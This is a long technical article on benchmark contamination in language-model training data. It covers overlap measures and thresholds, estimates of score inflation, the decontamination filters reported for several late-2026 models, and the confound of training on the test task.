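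Suppose a 40-token item contains two separate runs of ten tokens that occur in different training documents. With n = 8, the item scores 18% under NGRAM-MATCH (6 of its 33 8-grams), 50% under TOKEN-MATCH and 25% under LONGEST-MATCH. Long word problems pick up many short matches like these, some of them by accident, such as the phrase "a mosaic with chips of" from GSM8K. LONGEST-MATCH counts only the longest match in each item, which probably explains why it was the only metric that showed significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. It showed them only for Llama models.

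The count of 54 comes from an inexact test. The error formula overstates the noise because the clean items are also part of the full benchmark. But picking the highest z-score from many thresholds makes chance results look significant.

Using the best measure, the estimated performance gain (EPG) from contamination for Llama 1 65B was 25 points on Big Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. Earlier model reports had mostly found that contamination had little effect. Singh and colleagues attribute this to poorly chosen measures and thresholds, and think the GPT-3 and PaLM rules required too much overlap before counting an example as contaminated.

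### Shorter matches and lower thresholds

The researchers tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, when the n-grams were longer than 8 tokens, the clean part still contained items that had raised the score, judging by the EPG.

Their worked example is Llama 1 65B on PIQA, a benchmark that asks which of two solutions achieves a practical goal. With NGRAM-MATCH at n = 8, 67.9% of the items had some match in the training data. That share fell to 33.8% at n = 10, below 20% at n = 13, and below 10% at n = 20. The highest EPG was about 4 points for the three longer lengths. At n = 8 it was clearly higher, and with the closely related TOKEN-MATCH it was 10 points or more.

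This is evidence against the 13-gram rule, although *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open pre-training dataset, still describes 13 as a common size. It counts only the words left after removing frequent ones such as "the". Singh and colleagues tested nothing below 8, so they have not shown that 8 is best. They also count tokens rather than words, and eight tokens of English are usually only about six words.

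PIQA is a doubtful example, however. The researchers scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two solutions, and any familiar phrase in the correct solution can raise its probability, even if the model never saw the question. Singh and colleagues found that matches in the answers alone ordered PIQA and HellaSwag items better than matches anywhere in the item, and they question whether the extra matches on such benchmarks are contamination. A filter that removed every training text containing a familiar phrase from a solution would discard ordinary English. The same preference for n = 8 on other benchmarks is better evidence.

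Ignoring matches that occurred only once in the training data missed items that seemed to help, so a single occurrence was enough to count. Allowing up to five differing tokens within a match hardly changed the order of the items.

No single threshold suited all benchmarks, but for a given benchmark nearly the same one suited every model. These are the best thresholds for LONGEST-MATCH:

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 1 65B |
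|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 5% | 5% |
| MMLU | 8% | 8% |
| MBPP | 8% | 8% |
| HumanEval | 11% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 12% | 11% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 18% |
| MATH | 20% | 22% |

For benchmarks with a significant EPG, the best threshold had a standard deviation of 0.02 between models and 0.1 between benchmarks. Some of the variation between benchmarks arises because the best measure also differed by benchmark, but even for one measure, the best thresholds in the table span a fourfold range.

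These thresholds are well below those in common use, except the ones for TriviaQA and MATH, which are close to 20%. *Infini-gram mini* applies the same cutoffs of 20% and 80% to 24 benchmarks, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning filter requires half of an item's 8-grams to match. The comparison is loose because the measures differ. But a match has at least eight tokens, so at a threshold of 10%, one match is enough to mark any item shorter than 80 tokens.

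### Are the marked items just easier?

An EPG of 15 points shows that a model does better on marked items, which may have leaked or may just be easier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer copies of those circulate. Big Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, from sorting words to evaluating logical expressions, so an overlap measure might also just separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

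Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search through arbitrary measures could favor one that flags easy items. They think such a measure is unlikely to do well on many benchmarks, but it could if the easy items in every benchmark recur online.

The same doubt applies to their finding that larger models often benefit more from contamination. One GSM8K question involves assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", where it followed a different number. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think this is probably a real case of contamination, but larger models are also better at arithmetic, which could also explain the result.

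A control model trained without the leaked data can separate the two explanations. Suppose it scores 50% on the invented benchmark and 40% on the benchmark's 120 clean questions. Then about 10 of the 15 points reflect easier questions, leaving about 5 for contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a detector based on a model's internal activations, recommends using a panel of reference models to estimate each item's difficulty, then resampling the marked and unmarked groups until they are equally hard. Xiao and Cheng avoid the problem by comparing each item with its own paraphrase, but that check failed on models trained on reworded questions.

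Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested ConTAM's way of choosing a threshold in a case where the true score was known. They used two 8-billion-parameter models with the same training, except that one had also seen test items from five benchmarks. The other model's score served as the true score. They drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them leaked, and checked how close each correction came to the true score. Their overlap score measured how predictable an item's text was to the model, so the experiment tests the choice of threshold and the subtraction, but not n-grams. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

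| Leaked items | No correction | EPG method | Best combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |

The method worked well when leaks were heavy and random, and badly when the leaked items were easy. A model would have answered most of the easy items correctly anyway, so the leak barely changed its score, but removing those items makes the test harder. Better detection would not have helped. When the leaked items were easy, the method marked 32% of the test set, close to the true 30%, and the score it produced was still off by 14.8 points. In the other cases, it usually marked about 60%, twice the true share.

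The combined method starts with "spiking", in which developers add some test items to the training data at known rates. They use these items as examples of memorised items to calibrate the detector, and ten can be enough. A second model then predicts whether the answer to each leaked item would have been right without the leak. This also failed when the leaked items were mostly easy or mostly hard.

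A small EPG is also weak evidence that contamination had little effect, because missed duplicates stay in the clean part and shrink the difference. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) shows in a simulation that even a modest miss rate does this once a fair share of the benchmark has leaked. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models, finds differences within 2.5 points on most benchmarks after removing the detected overlaps and concludes that contamination had limited impact, but missed duplicates could have hidden a larger effect.

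### Code problems with and without close matches

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) made the same subtraction for code models in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, and they had something close to a control.

They slid a window through the training code one character at a time and measured the character-level edit distance between each stretch and a benchmark's reference solution. They then ran the 500 closest programs for each problem through Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees. A problem's score is the higher of the two similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each measure caught copies that the other missed. One MBPP solution appeared in the training code as a comment, which scored 91 on text and 0 on structure. A renamed copy of another solution scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

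StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of HumanEval. Without the problems that had a perfect match, it solved 22.6%. Without those above 90 it solved 15.2%, and without those above 80 it solved 20.0%. The EPG is therefore 7.9, 15.3 and 10.5 points. Subtracting neighbouring groups shows why it rises and then falls:

| Closest match in the training code | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
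| 100 | 31 | 20 |
| above 90, below 100 | 34 | 15 |
| above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 |
| 80 or lower | 60 | 12 |

Matches between 80 and 90 brought no visible benefit, so flagging them removes problems that the model mostly failed. Using ConTAM's z-score would give a threshold of 90. For phi-1, too, only the closest matches were associated with a higher score, although that study used a different similarity scale.

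The matched problems could again be the easier ones, as some of those that matched phi-1's exercises seemed to be. Riddell and colleagues checked this by comparing models trained on two different collections. On MBPP, 104 of the 500 test problems had a perfect match in The Stack, which StarCoderBase trained on, but only two of these also had one in the Pile, which CodeGen-NL trained on. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 problems and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, with 16 billion parameters, solved 11.5% of the 104 and about 22% of the rest. The matched problems were, if anything, harder for a model that had trained on almost none of their solutions, which is good evidence that StarCoderBase's advantage on them came from its training data. However, CodeGen-NL is a much weaker model, so its scores are an imperfect measure of how hard the problems are for StarCoderBase.

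The check doesn't work for HumanEval. Of the 20 problems with a perfect match in the Pile, 16 also had one in The Stack, so neither model can serve as a control for the other. The 15.3 points therefore remain an upper estimate of contamination's effect, and a good deal of that gap may come from differences in problem difficulty.

A training file can also match a solution perfectly without helping the model solve the problem. The search compared only solutions, and many of these are a single line, such as `return min(xs)`. Dolos gave a perfect score to the pair `return (n % 10)` and `return (b << 1)`, which have the same structure but do different things. Removing every training file with such a match would discard a lot of code and do little to protect the benchmark. StarCoderBase also failed some problems whose solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data, because it did not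 connect the code with the problem description.

Small clean parts make these estimates noisy. The strictest cut leaves 60 HumanEval problems, and a score of 20% on them has a standard error of 5 points. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) calculates EPG for MMLU from 513 questions, nine per subject, so one answer changes a subject's score by 11 points. When a measure marks nearly the whole benchmark, as GPT-3's did with DROP, ConTAM cannot be used to check whether the marks are right.

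### From marking test items to removing training examples

ConTAM's thresholds should not be copied into a fine-tuning filter. Singh and colleagues designed the method to mark test items after pre-training, where marking one too many makes the test slightly smaller. In a fine-tuning filter, the same mistake can discard many training examples, because one test item may match hundreds of them, and the EPG has no term for this loss. At the best MMLU threshold of 8%, a single eight-token match marks any question under 100 tokens. Used as a removal rule, this would delete every training example that shares eight consecutive tokens with any such question.

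The evidence on match length carries over better to fine-tuning. If items with only a short match gained from pre-training, where that match may be one sentence among a trillion tokens, a 13-gram filter probably also misses score-raising overlap in a small set that the model is trained on several times. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* already uses an 8-gram window on its post-training data. LONGEST-MATCH also suits a filter because a filter judges one example at a time, whereas the other measures add up fragments from different documents that no single example contains in full.

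Overlap measures also treat all matching text alike, though answers seem to matter more than questions. When Jiang and colleagues added only the passages of SQuAD to a small model's pre-training data, its score rose from 9.1 to 9.8. When they also added the questions and answers, it reached 11.5. Fine-tuning examples usually include an answer, so the same amount of overlap may do more harm in fine-tuning data than in pre-training data.

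ConTAM's results come from models that had not been fine-tuned, and later work by one of its lead authors shows that fine-tuning can increase the effect of contamination on scores. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pre-training, the contaminated versions had almost no advantage. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' ordinary training problems, which contained no test items, and a gap of roughly 2 to 4 points opened in nearly every case.

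On GSM8K, a gap of that size is only one or two standard errors for a single model, so the evidence comes from seeing it repeatedly across models. This pattern suggests that ConTAM, applied before fine-tuning, would classify some harmful matches as false alarms. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked.

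Developers who fine-tune can measure the effect of overlap directly by training again without the matched examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a simple version of this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks gave 53.3%. Both models were tested on the same items, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the 10.8-point gap. To choose a threshold this way, a developer would repeat the comparison at several levels of strictness. At each level, the developer would also train a model with the same number of examples removed at random, a control that was missing for phi-1.

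## Filters in three model releases of late 2026

Retraining a model at several levels of filter strictness is expensive, and developers of large models rarely do it. Three teams that published reports on new models in October and November 2026 described their filters in unusual detail, but none reported a comparison of scores with and without the filter. Nvidia's team used a judge model to catch paraphrases and translations. The K2-Horizon and daVinci-Prover teams were more concerned with avoiding accidental matches, so they counted only identical or nearly identical text as a match.

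### Nemotron 3.5: a shortlist and a judge

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives a second reason to filter, besides inflated scores. Developers use the same benchmarks during training to monitor progress and choose which saved version of the model to keep, so leaked items can lead them to release a worse model.

Nvidia's pipeline compared the data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with 30 benchmarks, in four stages:

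1. Normalisation reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Candidate retrieval gives each pair of sample and benchmark question two scores. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word runs that occur in the sample. For semantic overlap, the pipeline cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two windows. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each score alone.
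3. Verification passes a shortlisted pair to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or its verbatim overlap at least 0.5.
4. Removal deletes a sample if the judge finds severe contamination in any of its pairs.

The windows solve a problem from the first section, where a single vector for a 4,000-token file hid the benchmark function inside it.

The judge picks one of six labels. An invented example of a test question is "A shop sells pens at 3 for $2. How much do 12 pens cost?"

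| Label | Training problem | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | the same text | yes |
| Paraphrase | Three pens cost $2. What is the price of a dozen? | yes |
| Answer leakage | Pens are 3 for $2 and rulers $1.50 each. What do 12 pens and 2 rulers cost? | yes |
| Method leakage | Apples are 5 for $3. What do 20 apples cost? | yes |
| Style overlap | A shop sold 30 pens on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. How many did it sell in all? | no |
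| No contamination | What is the capital of Peru? | no |

Removal also requires a high rating for unfair advantage, so a sample that shares a method with a test question can stay if the judge rates the advantage as small. The apple problem might well stay, since every model can already apply the method, but a variant of an olympiad problem might be removed.

### How well the judge found altered questions

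To test the pipeline, Nvidia's team altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used 13 kinds of alteration, most at four strengths. This produced 4,361 versions of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 9,702 of the GPQA questions, or 49 of each original. As clean examples, they added 12,763 unaltered questions from two other benchmarks in the same fields.

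The judge detected 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged one clean example. On Terminal-Bench, verbatim overlap alone detected 26.3% of the altered tasks at a threshold of 0.5, and semantic overlap alone detected 61.2% at 0.85, both without false positives. The next table combines all three signals.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
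|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100% | 100% |
| Buried among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cropped to the beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Made more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the misses are harmless, because a question that has lost most of its words still counts as a miss even though it may no longer reveal the original.

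The shortlist is a more serious limitation. It holds at most 24 samples per question, so a single run over a pool with 49 versions of each question could have found at most 49% of them. The published detection rates must come from a different arrangement, perhaps a separate run for each alteration. If real data contained hundreds of paraphrases of a question, most of them could remain after filtering. Nvidia processed its training data in shards. The problem would be smaller if the limit applied to each shard separately, but the paper does not specify whether it did.

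The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice. In the training data, the judge found severe contamination in around 3% of the pairs it examined. Every removed sample had at least one such pair, so the judge must have examined at least about 690,000 pairs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, up to a third of the removals would be mistakes. The test suggests a far lower rate, but its clean examples came from other benchmarks. Real candidates include many close variants of the test questions. Nvidia's team describes typical decisions by the judge but gives no error rate for them.

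The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. Of these, 14,793 were for supervised fine-tuning and 5,878 for reinforcement learning. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total. Of those questions, 1,254 were from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and made up about a tenth of that benchmark. The pipeline found matches for a quarter of the questions in MATH-500, but none for eight benchmarks, most of them recent sets of agentic or expert-level tasks.

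Many of the removed samples would have passed an n-gram filter. Some were MATH-500 problems in Chinese, occasionally changed to ask for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator. Others contained the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, as an intermediate step. However, Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts, with different file paths and extra setup instructions.

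### K2-Horizon: weighted 8-grams

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the six K2-Horizon models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Its team used a modified version of decon, the filter from Olmo 3. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team raised decon's match length for questions from a default of 5 tokens to 8, but Spiesberger and colleagues list the default as 13.

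Like Olmo 3's version, the filter extends each match into the neighbouring text and treats question, answer and passage separately. A document that copies a complete item scores higher than one that copies only the question, and the team removed documents that scored 0.85 or more.

This score gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Suppose a test question has ten 8-grams, six from a stock instruction and four from the problem itself. A document that contains only the instruction shares 60% of the 8-grams. If each stock 8-gram counts as 1 and each of the others as 4, the overlap is 6 out of 22, or 27%. The weighting automatically discounts generic phrases, which the Olmo team had to list by hand. Short items also have to match more closely than long ones.

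The published table lists 197,149 matches in 88,625 removed documents. Two datasets are missing from it because the team had not finished cleaning them. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 85% of the matches, while CRUXEval has only four, as one might expect for functions that a model wrote for the benchmark. About 172,000 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would have missed only 13% of all the listed matches. The table does not show how many more matches a threshold below 0.85 would have caught.

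### The benchmarks that K2-Horizon did not clean

The K2 team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 it says it reports results on. It left in any matches for the other 190, or 181 if the 208 counts entries in the team's registry, where the 18 benchmarks have 27 entries.

Exact copies left in the fine-tuning data may raise K2-Horizon's scores in later tests on the benchmarks the team did not clean, even though the team's own scan found those copies. A rival model whose developers had removed such copies could then look worse than it should by comparison. The risk varies by benchmark, and *K2-Horizon* gives no match counts for the ones that were not cleaned.

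The team has released its pre-training data, so outsiders can repeat the scan before choosing a benchmark. The scan also recorded the file and line of every match. If the team published those records, testers could at least see which items had leaked, although scoring only the remaining items has the problems described in the previous section.

*K2-Horizon* reports results on three uncleaned benchmarks that are not among the 27 entries: Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The 18 seem to be the benchmarks for the base models, before post-training. The team may have screened its later training data separately, but Nvidia found Terminal-Bench tasks and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in training data.

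Uncleaned benchmarks can also influence how developers build a model. The K2 team chose its mixture of pre-training data by predicting scores on 13 benchmarks. Four of them (HellaSwag, PIQA, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande) are not among the 27 cleaned entries. If one candidate mixture contained more copies of those tests than another, its predicted score could have been too high. The effect is probably small, since each prediction averages 13 benchmarks, but avoiding this kind of mistake is Nvidia's second reason for filtering.

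Keeping these matches can hardly have saved much data, because the filter flagged at most 0.01% of documents in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match. There may be good reasons to keep matches with some benchmarks, such as those whose passages come from Wikipedia, but the paper gives none.

### daVinci-Prover: matching the theorem

daVinci-Prover writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A Lean theorem states its assumptions and conclusion in a formal notation, so a filter can compare these directly and ignore how anyone has described the problem in English. Here is an invented example, which proves that the sum of two odd integers is even:

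```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  exact ha.add_odd hb
```

The filter in *daVinci-Prover* deletes comments and the proof, which here is everything from `:=` onwards. It then replaces the theorem's name with a placeholder:

```lean
theorem NAME (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)
```

Only the theorem's signature remains, and the filter searches the benchmarks for an exact match. A copy with a different proof therefore still matches. This suits theorem proving, because the statement is the whole test item and a model may prove it in any way.

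The filter would still miss a copy of a theorem that uses `m` and `n` in place of `a` and `b`, because it replaces only the theorem's name. The software that checks daVinci-Prover's proofs already uses a better comparison to make sure that the model has not changed the theorem. It compares elaborated types, the internal form that Lean works out for each statement. Lean ignores variable names when it compares these forms, so the same check would catch the renamed copy. It would be slower, and it would still treat `Odd a` and `a % 2 = 1` as different assumptions.

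The minimum length also excludes some real copies. The signature above has 27 tokens, which meets the minimum of 20, but only 63 of the required 80 characters. A match would count automatically only if the original statements were identical byte for byte or a recorded link showed that one came from the other. For problems in ordinary language, the filter requires an exact match of the whole statement with at least 12 content tokens. The team set approximate matches aside for manual review but doesn't report how many there were or the outcome.

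After confirming a match, the team removed the whole parent example, the complete record of work on a problem before the pipeline cut it into pieces of up to 32,000 tokens. A piece from the middle of a long proof attempt may not contain the theorem's statement, so a filter that checked each piece separately would miss it. The team also removed duplicate pieces.

The filter found 29 of the 2,137 evaluation problems in the mid-training data, 16 of them from miniF2F, a set of 244 olympiad-style problems. The matched examples contained at most 11.55 million tokens, or 0.034% of the data. That is about 400,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to 110 samples of average length. The total is probably this large because the team used source theorems to generate several kinds of training material, including proof plans, searches for individual steps and corrections of failed attempts. One leaked theorem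 can therefore end up in many training examples, so it makes sense to filter the source problems before generating anything from them.

Renamed copies may have remained, but the scores show no sign that they had much effect. Mid-training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 11.9 points on miniF2F, where exact copies had been most common, and by 17.3 points on FATE-M, a set of algebra exercises for which the filter had confirmed no overlap.

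### Comparing the shares removed

| | Nemotron 3.5 | K2-Horizon | daVinci-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | post-training | mainly pre-training | mid-training |
| Unit compared | problem statement | question, answer and passage | theorem signature or full problem statement |
| Closeness required | judge finds severe contamination | weighted 8-gram score of at least 0.85 | exact match after clean-up |
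| Doubtful matches | judge decides, and milder cases stay | stay if they score below 0.85 | manual review |
| Unit removed | sample | document | parent example with all its pieces and copies |
| Share removed | about 0.09% of samples | at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset | at most 0.034% of tokens |

The last row does not show which training set was cleanest, partly because the three percentages have different denominators. For example, if a filter removes one document of 100,000 tokens and keeps 999 documents of 1,000 tokens each, it removes 0.1% of the documents but 9% of the tokens.

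Even with the same denominator, the share removed depends on the filter as well as the data. With p, r and f as defined in the section on reinforcement learning data,

share removed = rp + f(1 − p)

Three invented datasets all lose 0.09%:

| Duplicates in the data (p) | Caught (r) | Clean examples flagged (f) | Removed | Duplicates left, as a share of the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 90% | 0% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
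| 0.90% | 10% | 0% | 0.09% | 0.81% |
| 0.04% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0% |

The second dataset keeps 81 times as many duplicates as the first, and more than half of the examples removed from the third were removed by mistake. When a filter removes only a small share of a dataset, the data may be clean or the filter may be missing most duplicates. K2-Horizon's filter would have kept the Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems that Nvidia's pipeline removed.

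How much a filter removes also depends on which benchmarks it covers. Old public question sets such as MMLU have had years to spread across the web, so a filter that covers them will remove more than one that covers only recent tests. The share of benchmark questions with a match depends on the choice of benchmarks too. It was 6.0% for Nemotron 3.5 and 1.36% for daVinci-Prover, but much of the difference could come from MMLU-Pro and from Nvidia's looser definition of a match.

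Detection rates on planted duplicates, which only Nvidia reports, are more useful because they estimate r directly. Comparing the training sets themselves would require running one filter over all three with the same list of benchmarks.

### What closed-model developers disclose

Outsiders cannot search the training data of a closed model, so they depend on the developer's description of its filter. Anthropic described its filter for Claude Opus 4.5 in enough detail for Spiesberger and colleagues to test a version of it. In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary of the card, Anthropic filtered the whole training corpus and also used perceptual hashing, which can find resized copies of images because it gives similar images similar fingerprints. According to the same summary, some leakage is inevitable despite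 these measures. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's solutions with the official one and rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the model had memorised it. This check happens after training, when it is too late to remove contaminated examples. Anthropic has released several models since, most recently those announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the April description may be out of date.

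OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it in September, to clarify which of its alignment evaluations its staff had built after training. Items written after training cannot have been in the training data, so these tests need no overlap filter unless they reuse older material. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), criticised the card for not always explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations. They said it omits even the number of test items in an internal benchmark on hallucination.

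In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 that refers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for details of how it processed the training data. According to a blog post by Kili Technology, Google's report on Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, mentions that Google filtered the data against benchmarks but does not describe the method. Kili Technology argues that contamination cannot explain Gemma 4's gain on the 2026 AIME, because the contest took place after the January 2025 cutoff for pre-training data. That rules out leaks in pre-training, but developers often collect fine-tuning data much later.

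## Training on the task without any test items

A model can be well prepared for a test even after an overlap filter has removed every copy and paraphrase of the test items from its training data. If developers train it on thousands of multiple-choice questions that match nothing in MMLU, its MMLU score may rise because it has practised answering multiple-choice questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. To measure its effect, the researchers trained 56 models on the same practice questions and compared their scores before and after.

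The term also covers less deliberate forms of practice. Some developers include instructions and question-answer pairs in their pre-training data. Others, such as the K2-Horizon team, choose between data mixtures by comparing benchmark scores, which favours text that resembles the tests. Reports on new models began to mention such methods in late 2023, so the researchers divided their models into those trained before and after November 2023.

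### The same practice for 56 models

All 56 were base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the most recent dated from mid-2024. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation in pre-training, the researchers fitted this equation to their scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and r is the score from guessing. C is the pre-training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and c marks the point below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used a similar amount of compute to Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion.

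The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 problems from two mathematics collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and the lead disappeared.

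| Groups compared | MMLU gap before | MMLU gap after | GSM8K gap before | GSM8K gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

The "after" columns give the size of the gap regardless of which group was ahead, and none of these gaps is statistically significant. For the second row, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the task for one epoch. The copies then led the original older models by about as much as the newer models did, and this lead disappeared after both groups were trained further on the task.

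Before fine-tuning, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training compute to score above chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. Pythia models of every size scored no better than chance before fine-tuning, but afterwards they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

So much fine-tuning might erase some real differences between the models, but it did not erase all of them, since models with more compute still scored higher. The MMLU practice questions can hardly have supplied the missing knowledge of 57 subjects, so the older models probably learned mainly how to answer multiple-choice questions. GSM8K is less clear, because training on 600,000 word problems could teach a model to solve word problems. In that case, the newer models' original lead reflected a real skill that the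 older models then acquired.

### Is this contamination?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish training on the task from contamination because a model can benefit from it without seeing any benchmark data. It also falls outside Angulo and colleagues' definition of direct contamination.

The researchers also tested whether leaked items could explain the newer models' lead. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers presented the same items as multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Training on the MMLU training questions reduced them to 1.4 and 0.9. On MMLU itself, the gap fell from 6.8 to 0.8 points when the researchers scored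 answers as continuations instead of using lettered options.

If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. This argument is good but not conclusive, because recall can depend on format, as the reversed assertions in CRUXEval suggest. ARC's original items have lettered options, so a leaked copy might help a model only when the test also shows the letters.

The gap's disappearance after practice is better evidence, since memorised answers should have kept the newer models ahead. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out every leak. In a related analysis, the newer models' remaining lead after practice had a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. An average advantage of about one point on MMLU, or six on GSM8K, could have gone unnoticed. A single heavily contaminated model would also barely change an average over 56 models.

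Results on newer benchmarks support the practice explanation, with some exceptions. These results come from the same fine-tuned models as before, with no practice data made for the new tests.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Big Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

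The organisers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because they considered both benchmarks free of contamination. GPQA restricts access to its questions, and MuSR was new. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both, and training on other questions closed the gap.

On MMLU-Pro and MATH, the remaining gap is statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. With MMLU-Pro cut to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which is no longer significant. The practice may therefore have to resemble the test quite closely. It is also possible that newer models really are somewhat better at hard questions.

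Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the task to training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise want every model to have the same practice on the task before a comparison, since they see no way to detect or forbid such practice.

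Whether to make this adjustment depends on how the reader will use the model. Scores after equal practice are more relevant to someone choosing a base model to fine-tune, while unadjusted scores are more relevant to someone using a model as released, who benefits from whatever practice its developers gave it. In the preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that equal practice moved a model by 7.7 places on average, and by up to 21, in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models.

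### Input-output prediction as ordinary training

Since Gu and colleagues' experiments with CRUXEval, developers have made input-output prediction part of normal training for code models.

*SemCoder* (2024), an early example, describes a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about what code does. When it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, it scored 46.9% on CRUXEval's input prediction and 47.9% on output prediction, compared with 42.2% and 43.6% for DeepSeekCoder, a model of the same size. On the output-prediction part of LiveCodeBench, which uses human-written solutions to contest problems, SemCoder scored lower than DeepSeekCoder, at 38.0% to 44.5%. The CRUXEval gain evidently did not carry over to a very similar task with different programs, at least for direct answers.

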